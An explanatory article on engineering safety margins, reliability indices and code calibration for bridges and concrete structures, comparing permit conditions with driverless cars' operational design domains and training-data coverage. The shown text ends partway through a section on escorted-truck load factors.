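# Safety margins for AI systems whose operating conditions are assumed to be controlled

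## Safety margins, design envelopes and controlled conditions

A safety margin is the distance between the conditions engineers expect a system to meet and those that would make it fail. Engineers often accept a smaller margin when someone undertakes to keep a load or condition within limits, as with overweight trucks on American bridges. A truck above the legal weight limit needs a permit, and for the heaviest loads the state can require that no other vehicle be on the bridge during the crossing. MassDOT's *Special Permit Vehicle Analysis Guidelines* (2025), a chapter of the Massachusetts bridge manual, lists this as a possible restriction. The engineer can then check the bridge for one heavy truck, whereas the ordinary rating assumes two or more side by side, as TxDOT's *Overweight Permit Loads* explains for Texas. The permit truck can therefore be heavier than the ordinary rating would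 allow, as long as the bridge is otherwise empty.

In the bridge example, the load is what the structure has to carry, including the truck, the bridge's own weight and an allowance for the bounce of a moving vehicle. The strength is the load it can carry. A limit state is the boundary beyond which a structure no longer meets its owner's requirements. *Principles of limit state design*, part of a model code from the Joint Committee on Structural Safety, separates ultimate limit states, such as rupture or overturning, from serviceability limit states, such as cracking or uncomfortable vibration. A bridge that sways too much under a truck may recover once the truck has gone, but passing an ultimate limit state is almost always irreversible, and the first occurrence counts as failure.

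A safety factor is strength divided by load. For example, TxDOT limits the stress from a permit truck to 75 percent of a steel member's yield capacity (the point where steel starts to deform permanently), which gives a safety factor of 1/0.75, or 1.33. The safety margin is strength minus load, and it is easier to work with when both quantities are uncertain.

The design envelope is the set of loads and conditions that something is designed to withstand or work in. Some of those conditions are natural, and engineers can only estimate them. Others are controlled conditions, which the design relies on someone to keep within limits. The empty lane is a controlled condition, and so is a crawling speed, for which MassDOT accepts a smaller allowance for bounce.

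### The reliability index

Two trucks with the same papers can weigh different amounts, and two beams of the same grade of steel can differ in strength. JCSS's *Annex C* therefore treats load and strength as random variables. Write R for strength and S for load. The safety margin is then M = R − S, which is random as well, and failure is the event that M is zero or less. The probability of that event, P_f, is usually a very small number, so engineers tend to quote a reliability index instead:

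β = −Φ⁻¹(P_f)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. If M is normally distributed, meaning it follows a bell curve, β is the number of standard deviations by which the average margin lies above zero. A higher β means a lower probability of failure.

| β | Calculated probability of failure |
|---|---|
| 2.3 | about 1 in 100 |
| 3.1 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 3.8 | about 7 in 100,000 |
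| 4.2 | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 4.7 | about 1 in 1,000,000 |

A small drop in β can greatly increase the chance of failure, as an invented bridge shows. Its strength averages 138 units with a standard deviation of 6, and the load in one crossing averages 100 with a standard deviation of 8. Both follow bell curves and are independent. The average margin is 38 and its standard deviation is the square root of 6² + 8², or 10, so β is 3.8. If the average load rises by 7 percent and nothing else changes, the average margin falls to 31 and β to 3.1, and failure becomes more than ten times as likely. If the load rises by 15 percent instead, β is 2.3 and the chance of failure is about 1 in 100. The ratio of average strength to average load falls only from 1.38 to 1.20 with that 15 percent rise, which understates how much the risk has grown.

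A β means little without the period it covers. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (2024), in a guideline for geotechnical engineers, states that a failure probability always refers to a period, such as one year or the 50-year design life in the Eurocodes, Europe's common structural codes. If the years are independent, a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 adds up to about 50 in 100,000 over 50 years, so the same structure has a β of 4.2 for one year and 3.3 for 50 years.

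JCSS describes its probabilities as degrees of belief, best estimates that can err in either direction, so β is not a forecast of how many bridges will collapse. The Joint Research Centre expects the observed failure rate to be lower than the calculated one, gross errors aside, because designs carry "hidden safety": simplified models that err on the safe side, dimensions that builders round up, and members stronger than their own checks require. But a bridge with hidden safety can also lose much of its margin without showing any sign of it for years.

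For controlled conditions, the most important caveat is that β leaves out failures from human error or ignorance. JCSS's *Target Reliability* excludes these failures and makes its required failure probabilities conditional on assumptions about quality assurance, such as supervision of design and construction. The Joint Research Centre likewise leaves gross errors to quality control and operating rules. This division is sensible because nobody has good statistics on such errors, but it means that the recorded β does not change when control lapses. For example, the invented bridge still has a recorded β of 3.8 after its load has risen by 15 percent.

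### The same terms for a driverless car

Driverless cars in California operate under similar permits. In November 2026, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles listed Nuro as approved to deploy its vehicles in San Mateo and Santa Clara counties at any hour, at 25 to 35 miles per hour, in fair weather, which includes light rain and light to moderate fog (California DMV, 2026). Mercedes-Benz had approval for its automated driving on named freeways in daytime at 40 miles per hour, but not on flooded highways or in heavy fog or snowstorms. The approval for Waymo's Jaguar and Zeekr cars is very wide, covering all hours, all speeds and all rain and fog within mapped areas.

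Engineers call such a set of stated conditions the operational design domain, and it serves as the design envelope of an automated system. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) takes the standard definition from the engineering society SAE International. That definition covers weather, place and time of day, as well as features of the road and traffic. Some of these are controlled conditions in the bridge engineer's sense. The vocabulary entry *operational design domain* gives the example of a system for low-speed traffic on freeways with good lane markings and no construction work. The car depends on a road authority to repaint those markings, and the authority may fail to do so.

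Each trained model inside the car is an AI component, meaning that it does one job within a larger system, such as picking out pedestrians in camera images. Its makers train and test it on a body of data, and any difference between that data and the inputs it receives in use is called distribution shift. The US National Academies' committee report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) warns against trusting a learned model on inputs outside the coverage of its training data. It also says that coverage is hard to define. Every camera image is far from every other when measured in raw pixels, and many projects train on data collected for another purpose.

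A driverless car effectively has two envelopes. Its permit describes one in words like "light rain". The other is the range of conditions its training data happened to cover, which nobody has written down. A dry street at noon with a new kind of delivery scooter on it is within the permit but quite possibly outside the training data.

The comparison with bridges is weakest on inspection. When a Massachusetts bridge has no surviving documents, MassDOT expects the engineer to measure it and test samples of its materials until its safe capacity is known. The National Academies see no equivalent for a large trained model, because its internals are too hard to understand for an inspector to find gaps in coverage by examining them.

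### Three situations that people confuse

After a failure, or a near miss, somebody usually says that the conditions were exceptional. That can mean very different things.

An extreme event can still fall inside the design envelope. For example, the heaviest truck of the decade might cross a bridge in a gale, with both allowed for in the design. Safety margins exist for such events, and engineers often calculate them using the largest load in the whole reference period rather than a typical day's load. If the bridge still fails, either the engineers miscalculated or this is a rare failure that the reliability index β already accounts for. For Nuro's cars, moderate fog at two in the morning is such an event.

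It can also mean an event outside the envelope, such as a second heavy truck getting past the escort or snow falling in Santa Clara County. A rare event is not necessarily outside the envelope. JCSS has a class of "accidental" design situations for exceptional conditions, and a fire or collision that the designers provided for is inside the envelope however rarely it happens. An event outside the envelope breaks a stated condition at a particular time and place, so a person or instrument has a chance of noticing it. Rules for automated vehicles rely heavily on this chance of detection. California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, an order adopting rules for such cars, requires the manufacturer to name the operational design domain and certify that the car is designed to be incapable of driving itself outside it. The University of York's *Defining the operating environment* asks for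 evidence that the vehicle detects when its conditions no longer hold and then reaches a safe state, either by handing over to a human driver or by bringing itself to a condition of minimum risk. A runtime monitor is a mechanism that checks during use whether the conditions still hold.

A design envelope can also go out of date. US bridge engineers rate bridges against a few standard trucks. The Federal Highway Administration's *Advances in State Bridge Load Rating Processes and Practices* (2024) notes that the trucking industry has since introduced single-unit trucks that the older standard models do not represent. One of these trucks could cross a bridge legally and without setting off any alarm, even though a rating based only on the older models did not account for it. On a smaller scale, a manager at a haulage company that relies on routes it has driven before says in Transport Topics'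 *Oversize-Load Permit for I-5 Bridge Didn’t Guarantee Height Clearances* that repaving can raise a road by a few inches, so a clearance that was enough on the last trip may not be enough on the next.

This is the erosion of an assumption, in which gradual change makes a design assumption false without anyone deciding to drop it. Distribution shift can also be gradual, as when lane markings wear and new vehicles appear on the streets. If it happens suddenly, as with the first snow, it is an event outside the design envelope.

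An occasional breach of a controlled condition can become routine. A single car that slips past the escort and onto the bridge is an event outside the envelope. But if escorts get into the habit of waving cars through because nothing ever happens, the calculation that assumed an empty lane is wrong for every permit crossing.

Extra strength deals with extremes inside the envelope, and detection followed by a safe stop deals with many events outside it. Against erosion, extra strength only delays the problem, and a monitor that checks for the old conditions may show that they are all still met, so someone has to reassess whether the envelope is still right. For bridges, that means a new load rating, and FHWA lists the usual reasons for one as deterioration, an altered structure, heavier loads or a change of policy. Federal rules then allow at most 30 days to put up a weight-limit sign, counted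 from the rating that finds the need rather than from the day the traffic changed.

### How much to rely on control

How large should a margin be when people only assume that a condition is under control, and who checks the assumption?

The invented bridge gives a feel for the stakes. Suppose that with the other lane empty β is 3.8 for a crossing, and that other traffic would raise the average load by 15 percent and bring β down to 2.3. If the control fails in 1 crossing out of 100, the overall chance of failure per crossing is

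0.99 × 0.00007 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.00017

or about 17 in 100,000. This is more than double the figure for perfect control, and over half of it comes from the rare crossings where the lane was not empty. If control fails in 1 crossing out of 10, the overall figure is about 1 in 1,000. The bridge and the trucks are the same in both cases. Only the lapse rate differs, and a β calculated for an empty lane contains no information about that. The alternative is to give the control no credit at all and build for shared traffic from the start. Keeping β at 3.8 would then take an average strength of 153 instead of 138, about 11 percent more. Whether that is a waste of steel depends, again, on the lapse rate.

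The Massachusetts procedure divides the work of checking. On routes that the state does not analyse itself, an engineer hired by the permit applicant does the calculation and identifies the restrictions. The state reviews the report, a permits manager decides whether to issue the permit, and the driver must follow the restrictions on the day. The engineer who assumed an empty lane in the calculation need not be at the bridge when the truck arrives. The Texas guidance is more explicit that this condition is an assumption, stating that the analysis "usually assumes only one load on the bridge".

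The manufacturer of a driverless car states the conditions it can operate in, and the car does much of the checking that those conditions hold. The car can check as it drives, which is an advantage over a bridge, whose engineer is not there to check conditions when it is in use. But the National Academies report that existing machine-learning methods have difficulty determining whether a new input is well covered by the training data. The car may be able to detect that it has left the county, or that it is snowing, and still have no reliable way to detect that the street ahead differs too much from the streets it was trained on.

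## How structural codes set the size of a margin

An engineer designing an ordinary building usually applies partial factors from the code instead of calculating β. The engineer multiplies each load by one factor, reduces each strength by another, and checks that the reduced strength still exceeds the increased loads. A committee used β to set these factors in advance for a whole class of structures, a process called calibration. The committee's assumptions about loads, maintenance or supervision therefore carry over into every structure that follows the code, even if its designer never thought about them.

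American codes write the check as

φR ≥ γ_D·D + γ_L·L + …

where R is the strength that the code assigns to a member, D is the effect of the building's own weight, and L is the effect of people and furniture. Snow, wind and earthquakes add further terms. The strength factor φ is below 1 and the load factors γ are generally above 1. European codes divide the strength by a factor of 1 or more instead, which comes to the same thing.

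### From one safety factor to several

Until the 1960s, codes relied on a single safety factor. A designer might keep the stress in a steel beam below 60 percent of the stress at which steel yields, which gives a factor of 5/3. Nobody knew what risk of failure this implied, according to NIST's *Probability-Based Load Criteria for Structural Design*, a history by the engineer Bruce Ellingwood. The factor was a value judgement based on experience. Ellingwood thinks this works well while technology is stable or changes slowly, because engineers can then learn from experience as they revise the code.

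A single safety factor can be badly misleading when two loads oppose each other. Suppose the weight of a tall structure compresses one side of its base at 400 pounds per square inch, while the wind pulls on the same side at 500. The net pull is 100, so if the material can take a pull of 200, the safety factor appears to be 2. But if the wind load is only 20 percent higher, the net pull reaches 200 and the material fails. Ellingwood and three colleagues gave this example in a 1980 study for the US National Bureau of Standards, and noted that other engineers had blamed the same mistake for the failure of the Ferrybridge cooling towers in England. To catch the problem, Ellingwood and his colleagues recommended a separate factor for each load in such cases, 0.9 for the weight and 1.3 for the wind. This gives a net pull of 290, well above the 200 the material can take.

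Canadian engineers Siu, Parimi and Lind (1975) had already found a systematic way to choose several factors at once, described in *Practical Approach to Code Calibration*. They fixed the levels of safety beforehand, took a set of reference designs, and searched for factors that would maintain those levels. They tried the method on the proposed National Building Code of Canada, for four building technologies and 11 limit states.

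The US study extended the idea to one set of load factors for steel, concrete, timber, masonry and aluminium. Strictly, each material would need its own load factors, but many buildings mix materials, and several sets would have confused designers. The committee for each material chose its own φ to use with the common load factors. The factors entered the American load standard in 1982 and stayed essentially unchanged for two decades. Writers of American bridge codes took the same approach, and code writers in Canada, Australia, Japan and Europe adopted similar rules.

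### Calibration step by step

Köhler's (2020) lecture notes in *Calibration* apply the procedure to a beam that rests on two supports and carries its own weight and a single load at midspan.

Calibration starts with the range of structures the factors must cover, in this case the same beam at different lengths. The code writers then describe each load and strength by its average and standard deviation. For Köhler's beam, the standard deviation is 10 percent of the average for strength, 15 percent for self-weight and 40 percent for the load at midspan.

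If a code already exists, the next step is to calculate β for designs that comply with it. In the 1980 US study, β was about 3.0 for members that carry their own weight plus people or snow, 2.5 when wind was included and 1.75 for earthquakes. These values correspond to calculated failure probabilities of about 1 in 700, 1 in 160 and 1 in 25. Failure here means a member reaches its limit state, which doesn't necessarily bring down the building.

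The code writers must then choose a target β. Ellingwood and colleagues kept roughly the values that existing practice gave, even though these were lower for wind and earthquakes than for weight and snow. They acknowledged that the differences looked odd. The simplified wind and earthquake calculations might have overstated the danger, designs for weight and snow might have been stronger than necessary, or the wind and earthquake factors might have needed to rise. They left that debate to the profession.

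Finally, the code writers solve for the partial factors. For a single six-metre beam with a target β of 4.2, there are infinitely many solutions. Köhler gets the same beam by dividing the strength by 1.05 and multiplying the self-weight by 1.34 and the midspan load by 1.44, or by using 1.18, 1.10 and 1.31 respectively.

The difficulty is that the factors also have to work for other lengths. In a longer beam, self-weight accounts for more of the total load, and it is more predictable than the load at midspan, so factors that fit six metres miss the target elsewhere. A code cannot list new factors for every length. Köhler therefore looks for the one set that makes

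Σ (β_k − β_target)²

as small as possible, where β_k is the reliability index of the k-th design in the range. The best set is 1.08, 1.38 and 1.35, and the sum is then 0.026. With a single overall safety factor, the best possible sum is 1.88, about 70 times as large.

Real codes cover much more than one beam. Köhler, Hingorani and Sørensen (2023), in *Reliability Level of the Second Generation of the Eurocodes*, calculated β for 810 design cases across the main building materials and gave common types of structure more weight. Each country can choose among three versions of the rule for combining loads. With the most demanding version, the average β for a 50-year period was 3.74, close to the target of 3.8. The other two gave 3.51 and 3.48.

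Individual designs varied widely around these averages. Under the most demanding version, their reliability indices ranged from 2.4 to 4.5. Taken literally, those values mean failure probabilities from about 8 in 1,000 to about 3 in a million, for structures that all comply with the same code. One reason is that the Eurocodes multiply wind, snow and occupancy loads by the same factor of 1.5, although some of these loads are much harder to predict than others. When Köhler and colleagues let the factors differ, the best fit was 1.94 for wind, 2.35 for snow and 1.60 for occupancy, while the factor for permanent loads fell from 1.35 to 1.19. These changes roughly halved the spread. They call these results preliminary, and they know of no evidence that failure rates have risen in the roughly 20 years since countries began using the first Eurocodes.

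Formichi, Landi and Croce (2025), in *A consistent approach to the calibration of partial factors*, give a reason not to rush into higher factors. The official wind and snow maps of several European countries already overstate the loads, and the present factors meet the Eurocode targets when calibrators account for this bias. Calibrators who ignore it raise the factors, and builders then use more material unnecessarily. The finding also implies that if a weather service replaced a cautious snow map with an accurate one, new roofs would be weaker unless somebody raised the snow factor at the same time.

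### How scatter affects the margin

A simpler formula makes it easier to see what scatter does. Strength is roughly a product of several quantities, such as the quality of the material and the accuracy of its dimensions. The logarithm of a product is a sum, and sums of many independent quantities tend towards a bell curve. Engineers therefore often treat strength as lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. If the load is lognormal too, and neither scatter exceeds about 30 percent, the National Bureau of Standards study gives the approximation

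β = ln(mean strength / mean load) / √(V_R² + V_S²)

where V_R and V_S are the standard deviations of strength and load, each divided by its mean.

Suppose a hypothetical warehouse floor has V_R = 0.10 and V_S = 0.20. For a β of 3.8, the logarithm of the ratio of mean strength to mean load must be 3.8 × √(0.01 + 0.04), or 0.85, so the mean strength must be 2.34 times the mean load. If the supports of a hypothetical storage tank have the same scatter in strength but carry a steadier load, with V_S = 0.10, the ratio only has to be 1.71. The tank's supports then have the same calculated reliability as the floor, with 27 percent less mean strength for the same mean load.

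The formula also shows how a margin divides into partial factors. For the warehouse, a margin of 2.34 is the same as multiplying the mean load by 1.97 and the mean strength by 0.84. The load gets most of the margin because it varies more. The factors printed in codes tend to be closer to 1 because they apply to values that are already cautious. For loads that vary over time, the Eurocodes typically start from a value that the yearly maximum has only a 2 percent chance of exceeding. If the warehouse figures described yearly maxima, that value would be about 1.5 times the mean load, and a printed factor of about 1.3 would bring it to 1.97 times the mean.

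If the goods in the warehouse become 20 percent heavier on average, β falls from 3.8 to about 2.98, and the calculated probability of failure rises about twentyfold, from 7 in 100,000 to 140 in 100,000. *Load and Resistance Factor Design*, an account of the American method for steel, equates one unit of β very roughly with a factor of ten in probability, but this rule of thumb underestimates the change at this level of safety.

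The tank does worse under the same change. If its owner switches to a liquid that is 20 percent denser, β falls to 2.51 and failure becomes about 80 times as likely. If the average load stays the same but the operator stops keeping the level steady and V_S doubles to 0.20, β falls to 2.40 and failure becomes more than 100 times as likely. Codes allow smaller factors for some controlled loads and materials, and a structure designed with those smaller factors has less margin left when the control lapses.

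### What the bridge calibration took for granted

The averages and scatters have to come from measurements, which can be scarce. Andrzej Nowak carried out the original calibration for the present American bridge code around 1990. *Updating the Calibration Report for AASHTO LRFD Code* (Kulicki, Prucz and colleagues, including Nowak, 2007) later documented its basis.

No reliable data on American truck weights existed, so the calibration used a survey of 9,250 trucks in Ontario. The surveyors had tried to pick heavy trucks. The calibrators treated the sample as two weeks of traffic on a road with 1,000 trucks a day and extrapolated to the heaviest load in 75 years. They left two extremely heavy trucks out of the extrapolation as outliers.

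They also had to decide how often heavy trucks cross side by side. From limited observations, they assumed that about every 15th truck has another truck next to it, and that about every 450th has a practically identical one next to it, with the same axles and load. Kulicki and colleagues say there was almost no data on how alike such pairs are, and that these assumptions were entirely a matter of judgement.

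Late in the project, the code writers decided to assume 5,000 trucks a day instead of 1,000. They estimated that this would increase the effect of traffic by 2.5 to 3.5 percent, and raised the factor for traffic loads from 1.7 to 1.75. The increase is small because the heaviest truck among five times as many is only slightly heavier.

A general rise in truck weights, by contrast, would directly increase the load on a bridge. But the project had instructions not to allow for any growth in truck weights, such as might follow an increase in the legal limits. It also had to assume that maintenance would preserve every bridge's original strength. Both are controlled conditions in the sense of the previous section, and legislators and highway departments control them. A legislature can raise the weight limit without changing the bridge code. If trucks then got heavier, the margin would shrink even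 though the factor was still 1.75.

### Choosing the target

If code writers simply copy the β of past designs, they never find out whether those designs were too weak or needlessly strong. The alternative is to work the target out from costs. Köhler, in *Target Reliability II*, sets out the reasoning behind the values that JCSS recommends. A stronger structure costs more to build and is less likely to fail. The best design is the one where an extra euro spent on strength saves exactly one euro of expected losses. Where that point lies depends on the uncertainties and on the ratio

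(C₀ + H) / (C₁ · (r + ω))

where C₀ is the basic cost of construction, H is the loss from a failure, C₁ is the cost of additional strength, r is the interest rate and ω is the rate at which structures become obsolete. A higher ratio calls for a higher β. Doubling the full cost of a failure, with rebuilding included, has the same effect as halving the cost of extra strength.

JCSS condenses this into nine targets, which it calls tentative. They apply to ultimate limit states, and the probabilities are for one year.

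| Relative cost of extra safety | Minor consequences | Moderate consequences | Large consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | β = 3.1 (1 in 1,000) | β = 3.3 (5 in 10,000) | β = 3.7 (1 in 10,000) |
| Normal | β = 3.7 (1 in 10,000) | β = 4.2 (1 in 100,000) | β = 4.4 (5 in 1,000,000) |
| Small | β = 4.2 (1 in 100,000) | β = 4.4 (5 in 1,000,000) | β = 4.7 (1 in 1,000,000) |

To grade the consequences, JCSS adds the construction cost to the direct cost of a failure and divides the sum by the construction cost. A result below about 2 means minor consequences, as for a farm silo or a mast. Offices and apartment buildings fall between 2 and 5, and main bridges, hospitals and high-rise buildings between 5 and 10. Above 10, JCSS recommends a full cost-benefit analysis if the losses are also large in absolute terms, and warns that the conclusion might be not to build. The most common case is the middle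 of the table, with a β of 4.2.

The reliability target depends on the cost of safety as much as on the consequences of failure. When a load or strength scatters by more than 40 percent, as is common for earthquakes, high reliability becomes prohibitively expensive, so JCSS advises a lower target. This may partly explain the puzzle that Ellingwood and colleagues left open. Existing structures also usually get a lower target than new ones, because strengthening them costs more than adding material during design. A member that would break without warning should have a higher target than one that sags first and gives people time to act.

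Cost alone cannot set the margin when lives are at stake, so Köhler adds a minimum: whatever the cost calculation gives, society should spend at least what it is willing to pay to save one life, multiplied by the number of people a failure would kill.

Different committees still reach different targets. The Eurocodes use 3.8 over 50 years for ordinary buildings and 4.3 for buildings whose failure would have the most serious consequences. The JCSS value of 4.2 for one year is equivalent to 3.3 over 50 years by the conversion in the previous section. That allows about seven times the failure probability the Eurocodes aim for in ordinary buildings. The real gap is probably smaller, because the conversion treats the years as independent, which they are not. A weak beam stays weak from year to year, and if it survives its first heavy winters, it will probably survive similar ones later.

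The targets in the table presuppose quality assurance and exclude human error and ignorance, but anyone who copies the table can easily lose these two conditions. JCSS adds that the values are for structures as designed, "not as built". The Eurocodes are based on similar assumptions. The design rules in BSI's *Eurocode — Basis of structural and geotechnical design* (2026), the British edition of the new European code, assume skilled builders, adequate supervision, later inspection and maintenance, and use of the structure "in accordance with the assumptions". Countries have until March 2028 to withdraw conflicting national standards.

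Some invented numbers show how much excluding errors can matter. Suppose an office building has a target failure probability of 1 in 100,000 per year, and gross errors cause such buildings to fail at a rate of 1 in 10,000 per year. The total is then 11 in 100,000. If the committee raises β from 4.2 to 4.7, the calculated part becomes ten times smaller, but the total only falls to about 10 in 100,000. The owner would have done more good by spending the money for the extra steel on checking the drawings. Only surveys of actual failures can show whether errors really dominate to this extent.

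### Are the probabilities real?

JCSS does not offer its probabilities as forecasts. Its *Bayesian Interpretation of Probabilities* explains that the data are nearly always too scarce for that and that the world changes too quickly. It considers two alternatives.

One option is to treat the probabilities purely as tools for comparison. Then it doesn't matter whether the figure of 1 in 100,000 is true. A code that assumed more scatter, and accepted correspondingly higher failure probabilities, would be equally good as long as it led to the same structures on average. This position is modest and fits the way the US factors came about. But if the numbers mean nothing outside the procedure, engineers have no reason to update them when they measure a real bridge. They also cannot weigh them against money, so the cost-based targets in the table would make no sense.

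JCSS therefore prefers to interpret probabilities as degrees of belief. It claims only that careful estimates will be right on average over many decisions, provided the judgement in them is not consistently optimistic or pessimistic. Calibrating to common practice is meant to help prevent such bias.

Failures happen at the far ends of the curves, and Hansson (2006) points out in *Safe Design* that test data on materials often cannot distinguish between two curves that agree in the middle but differ greatly at the extremes. For the warehouse floor, replacing the lognormal curves with ordinary bell curves that have the same means and scatter raises β from 3.8 to about 4.35, which makes failure look about ten times less likely. JCSS standardises the types of curve because collecting enough data to choose between them is unrealistic. This makes designs comparable, but it does not show which of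 the floor's two failure probabilities is closer to the truth.

Hansson's larger argument is about what safety factors are for. Standard accounts list five things that they guard against:

- loads higher than expected
- materials worse than expected
- a flawed theory of how the structure fails
- ways of failing that nobody knows about
- human error

Only the loads and materials fit easily into a probability model. The other three are mostly mistakes in the theory or in how people apply it, and Hansson finds it hard to see how a calculation could correct for the possibility that it is wrong. He gives the example of a ship that an analyst has calculated to be practically unsinkable, so that lifeboats would cost more than a billion dollars per life saved. A good engineer would still install lifeboats, because the calculation might be mistaken. Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic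 design replace safety factors?*, conclude that engineers need both probabilistic analysis, for setting priorities and comparing safety measures, and safety factors, for dangers to which nobody can attach a meaningful probability.

Alfred Freudenthal, a pioneer of reliability theory, had taken the opposite view. He argued in *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design* that strength and load both vary, so their ratio, the safety factor, varies too, and no single value of it has any engineering significance beyond marking where its distribution lies. He thought the probability of failure should replace it. JCSS defends probabilistic methods more cautiously. It argues that judgement is inevitable with either approach and a probabilistic method at least makes it explicit, so a lack of data is no reason to return to the older methods. Vrouwenvelder (2014), in *Reliability based structural design*,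 holds that degrees of belief could in principle cover every kind of uncertainty, but acknowledges that engineers in practice also rely on other safety concepts, such as designing for robustness.

Clausen and Cantwell, in *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*, describe a safety factor as a way of reaching a decision, not a definition of an acceptable design. They say people use such rules because they are simple and because a decision often cannot wait for complete data. If they are right, part of the disagreement goes away, because someone could agree with Freudenthal that the probability of failure is what matters and still use a safety factor, since the true probability is unknown.

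Hansson is right that the calculation leaves things out, and JCSS says the same of its own numbers. But his argument does not help anyone choose the size of the factor, because it supports 1.5 and 3 equally well. Extra strength is also a poor defence against many errors. A floor with a ratio of 2.34 can survive if its designer underestimates the load by a fifth, but probably not if the designer forgets a column.

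Calibrating to past practice partly solves the problem of how large a margin should be. Older structures stood up despite the mistakes and gaps in knowledge of their time. New factors that lead to about the same strengths keep whatever protection the old ones gave, even if nobody knows what it protected against. Calibrators put that protection at risk when they move margin from one load to another, because their model accounts for only part of it. For example, the factor for permanent loads has been proposed for a cut from 1.35 to 1.19 because these loads are predictable, which makes the old factor higher than necessary in the model. But the old factor may also have covered for designers who left a layer of concrete out of their calculations, and the model doesn't include such errors.

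In practice, scatter and error are not cleanly separated either. For the dead weight of bridges, the Ontario authorities reported a scatter of 4 percent for factory-made parts and 8 percent for concrete cast on site. The American calibrators used 8 and 10 percent, from the 1980 study. Kulicki and colleagues explain that these figures include other uncertainties, such as human error. The β of an American bridge therefore allows for some everyday mistakes, while the JCSS targets exclude human error altogether, so the two are not quite the same quantity. Anyone who wants to lower a factor needs to know such details, which can be hard to recover. When Kulicki and colleagues tried to document the bridge calibration some 15 years later, much of the detail was unavailable. For the strength of steel and concrete, the original team had worked from published averages and scatters, without the underlying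 test results.

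## Smaller margins for controlled loads and materials

The usual Eurocode partial factors for reinforced concrete, 1.5 for the concrete and 1.15 for the steel bars, are already based on a "normal level of workmanship and inspection", according to the Institution of Structural Engineers' *Reduced reinforcement through reduced material partial factors*. If the contractor undertakes to do better than normal, the designer may use smaller factors. Under the older version of the code, which the Institution describes, the steel factor drops to 1.10 if the contractor keeps the dimensions of each member and the position of its bars within tighter limits, such as 10 mm for a member 400 mm deep. If the strength of the concrete also scatters by no more than 10 percent, the concrete factor drops to 1.4.

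These small changes can save a lot of steel in a column. Suppose the concrete carries 75 percent of the design load and the bars carry the rest. With a factor of 1.4, the same concrete is assumed to carry 80 percent, so the bars have to carry only 20 percent. Each bar is also assumed to carry slightly more than before, so the column needs about a quarter less steel. The Institution of Structural Engineers reports significant savings in steel, carbon and cost on UK projects that used such columns. The savings are smaller, or zero, for members whose size depends on stiffness or on minimum-reinforcement rules.

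In return, the contractor needs a quality system that ensures the tighter limits are met and records that they were. The Institution advises designers to raise this with the contractor early, since designers cannot place the bars more accurately themselves.

### From scatter to a partial factor

The 2023 Eurocode for concrete has a general formula for this trade in its Annex A. In the notation of the previous section, and with the usual values that Feiri, Lux and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways to Adjust Partial Safety Factors*, quote from the annex, it is

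γ = exp(0.8 · 3.8 · V) / μ

The designer divides the nominal strength by γ. V is the scatter of the strength, and μ is the ratio of mean to nominal strength. The target β for 50 years is 3.8, and 0.8 is the fraction of that target that the strength side has to cover. The corresponding fraction for the load side is 0.7. Both are below 1 because an unusually weak member seldom carries an unusually heavy load.

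For illustration, if μ = 1, a scatter of 0.15 gives a factor of 1.58 and a scatter of 0.10 gives 1.36. A contractor who cuts the scatter by a third therefore lets the designer provide 14 percent less strength.

Now suppose the designer uses 1.36 but the scatter on site is really 0.15. Solving the formula for β gives

β = ln(γ · μ) / (0.8 · V) = 0.304 / 0.12 ≈ 2.5

The calculated failure probability rises about 80-fold, from 7 in 100,000 to almost 6 in 1,000. The average strength hasn't changed, so an inspector who checked only averages would find nothing wrong.

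The figure of 80 assumes the 0.8 stays fixed, which exaggerates the effect when most of the uncertainty comes from the load. For the warehouse floor in the previous section, with a load scatter of 20 percent, the same lapse lowers β from 3.8 to 3.4 and makes failure about five times as likely. For the storage tank, whose load is steadier, β falls to about 3.0 and failure becomes about 20 times as likely, so controlling materials matters most where the load is also controlled.

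The formula can also overestimate β. Feiri and colleagues compared it with Monte Carlo simulation, which estimates the failure probability by drawing strengths at random many times. In their two examples, the formula gave β values of 4.29 and 4.98, while the simulation gave 3.57 and 4.56, so the formula understated the failure probability by factors of about 20 and 8. Part of the gap probably comes from their use of normal distributions for the inputs, since the formula suits lognormal strength better. Feiri and colleagues conclude that the method is convenient for a first estimate but may lead to unsafe designs, and that small changes in the assumed scatter can greatly change β.

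### Which kinds of control earn the credit

Real inputs are more complicated than a single V. Sýkora, Botte and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistic Models for Resistance Variables in fib Model Code 2020*, list the scatter behind the factor of 1.5 in a draft international code for concrete:

| Source of scatter in a short column | V |
|---|---|
| Strength of the test specimens | 0.10 |
| Difference between the specimens and the concrete in the building | 0.12 |
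| Area of the cross-section | 0.04 |
| Error of the design formula | 0.07 |

The combined scatter is the square root of the sum of the squares, or 0.176. With their values for the means, μ is 1.14, and the Annex A formula gives 1.49.

The largest source of scatter is the difference between the test specimens and the concrete in the building, which depends on factors such as workmanship and the concrete's position in the member. Even if a plant produced identical specimens, the combined scatter would only fall from 0.176 to 0.145. Good test results from the plant are therefore weak evidence that the column is under control.

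For the steel factor, the position of the bars matters more. A beam resists bending better the further its bars are from the opposite face, so a bar that sits too high weakens it. Sýkora and colleagues assume that in ordinary work on a beam where this distance should be 200 mm, it comes out 5 percent too short on average, with a scatter of 5 percent. Stricter control halves both numbers. With these figures, the Annex A formula gives a steel factor of 1.15 for ordinary work and 1.08 for strict control. If the designer uses 1.08 and the contractor does ordinary work, β is about 2.8 and failure is about 30 times as likely as intended.

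If someone measures the distance in the finished beam instead, the same formula gives about 1.04. This is a larger reduction than the 1.08, but it is based on a measurement of that beam rather than a promise about how people will work. The draft code recommends much lower factors for existing structures, partly because of such measurements and partly because it accepts a lower target β. Engineers may use those factors only if they have tested the concrete from the structure, checked the type and amount of reinforcement, and found no deterioration that significantly affects the structure. Sýkora and colleagues also warn that an investigation may reveal larger uncertainties than a designer would have assumed, in which case even the ordinary factors may be too small.

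### An empty bridge for an overweight truck

American bridge engineers also use a smaller margin when traffic is controlled. *Recalibration of LRFR Permit Live Load Factors* (Sivakumar and Ghosn, 2011–12) recommended a load factor of 1.10 for an escorted truck alone on the bridge and 1.40 for a special-permit truck that mixes with traffic. The same bridge can therefore carry an escorted truck 27 percent heavier than one that mixes with traffic.

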